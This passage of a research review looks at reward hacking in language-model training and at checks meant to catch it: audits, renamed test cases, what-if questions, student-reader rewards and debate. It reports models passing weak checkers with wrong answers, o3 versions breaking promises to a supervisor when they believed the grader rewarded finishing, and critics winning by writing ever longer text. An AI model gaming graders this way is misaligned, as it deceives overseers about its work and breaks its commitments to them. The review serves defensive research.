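They tried this on a small model that had to replace a string of digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2 per cent with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent with audits of a quarter of them.

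Those results are close to a best case, because the model had one obvious way to cheat, which a few audits could teach it to stop, and the auditor never made a mistake. But recited explanations take many forms, and human markers often disagree about individual criteria, so audits of explanations would probably have to cover more answers and would correct less.

### Learning what the grader wants

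A policy may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning one judge's blind spots. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Ordinary behaviour can't distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that follows its developer, because both act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

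The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Telling the models this in a prompt might have made them suspect a test. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

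The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on style, though the strength of the trend varied.

The percentages come from unfinished models, so they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also did not study explanations. But a policy with this habit might connect its facts when it predicts that a judge will look for connections, and stop when it predicts that the judge will count facts. Its scores on a test that resembled its training would then be a poor guide to how it explains things elsewhere.

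### Human checks as rewards

No one appears to have trained a policy with follow-up probes like Cho's, which quote the writer's answer and change one condition. Researchers have tried several related checks.

The simplest check applies the same answer to a changed case. In the logic puzzles where models had learned to list labels, the task is to find a rule such as "trains with a red car go east". Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, renamed the trains and checked the answer again. The rule still works after the renaming, but a listed label such as "train 0 goes east" doesn't. They then trained two copies of a model, one with the ordinary check and one with the renamed trains. The first copy increasingly learned answers that passed only the ordinary check, while the second hardly did.

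A policy could still get round this check by describing every eastbound train in full instead of naming it, since renaming the trains doesn't change their colours or shapes. Testing the answer on new trains that follow the same rule would expose this, because the answer describes only the original ones.

What-if questions have come close to being used as a reward. *MedGuideX* (2026) built a what-if check for clinical guidelines, in which the model had to infer a hidden fact about a patient and say what the guideline would recommend after one condition changed, but it used ordinary cases in the final training. In 1,123 of the what-if cases, more than one hidden fact fitted the evidence, but the check accepted only one. MetaRubric did train on changed cases, by pairing each prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, was different.

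Rewarding a model for correct answers to what-if questions would encourage it to use its facts, but would not necessarily improve its original explanation. To reward the explanation itself, a developer has to test what the explanation adds.

One way to check whether a text shows understanding is to give it to a reader who doesn't already know the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) rewards an explanation if it makes the correct solution more probable for a student model. In *RoDeL* (2026), a student model learns from the teacher's answers, and the teacher's reward depends on how well the student then answers questions. MetaRubric includes a multiple-choice quiz for a small reader model that sees only the policy's answer. The quiz leaves out questions the reader can answer without it.

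A policy can pass these tests by giving the solution away. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* describes this problem and adds a second term to the reward, which favours steps that make sense to a student who has seen only the question. In the spoon example, a quiz on facts would favour the recited list, because a reader can learn from it which material conducts better. The reader would need questions about saunas and snow instead. Training might then teach the policy to add "in a sauna, metal feels hotter" to every answer, so the questions would have to keep changing.

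Debate comes closest to a follow-up probe. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. In some runs, the model could also reply to the criticism. A weaker model read the solution and the criticism, then judged whether the answer was right. Without the criticism, the model being trained soon learned to fool the judge. With it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the trained model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without it. Training with an answer key reached 77.3 per cent.

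The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for careful criticism. The judge decided only whether the final answer was right, so the study doesn't show that debate rewards better explanations. If the questions always follow the same style, a policy could learn stock replies, such as "the same reasoning applies in reverse", that sound right for most questions that change a condition.

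Any of these checks becomes easier to pass by rote once it is part of the reward, because the policy is trained on it thousands of times. A developer could train on some kinds of change, such as saunas and snow, and keep others, such as oven gloves or thin foil, for audits. If the policy's score kept rising on the first set but stayed flat on the second, it would be learning the training questions rather than how heat reaches the hand.
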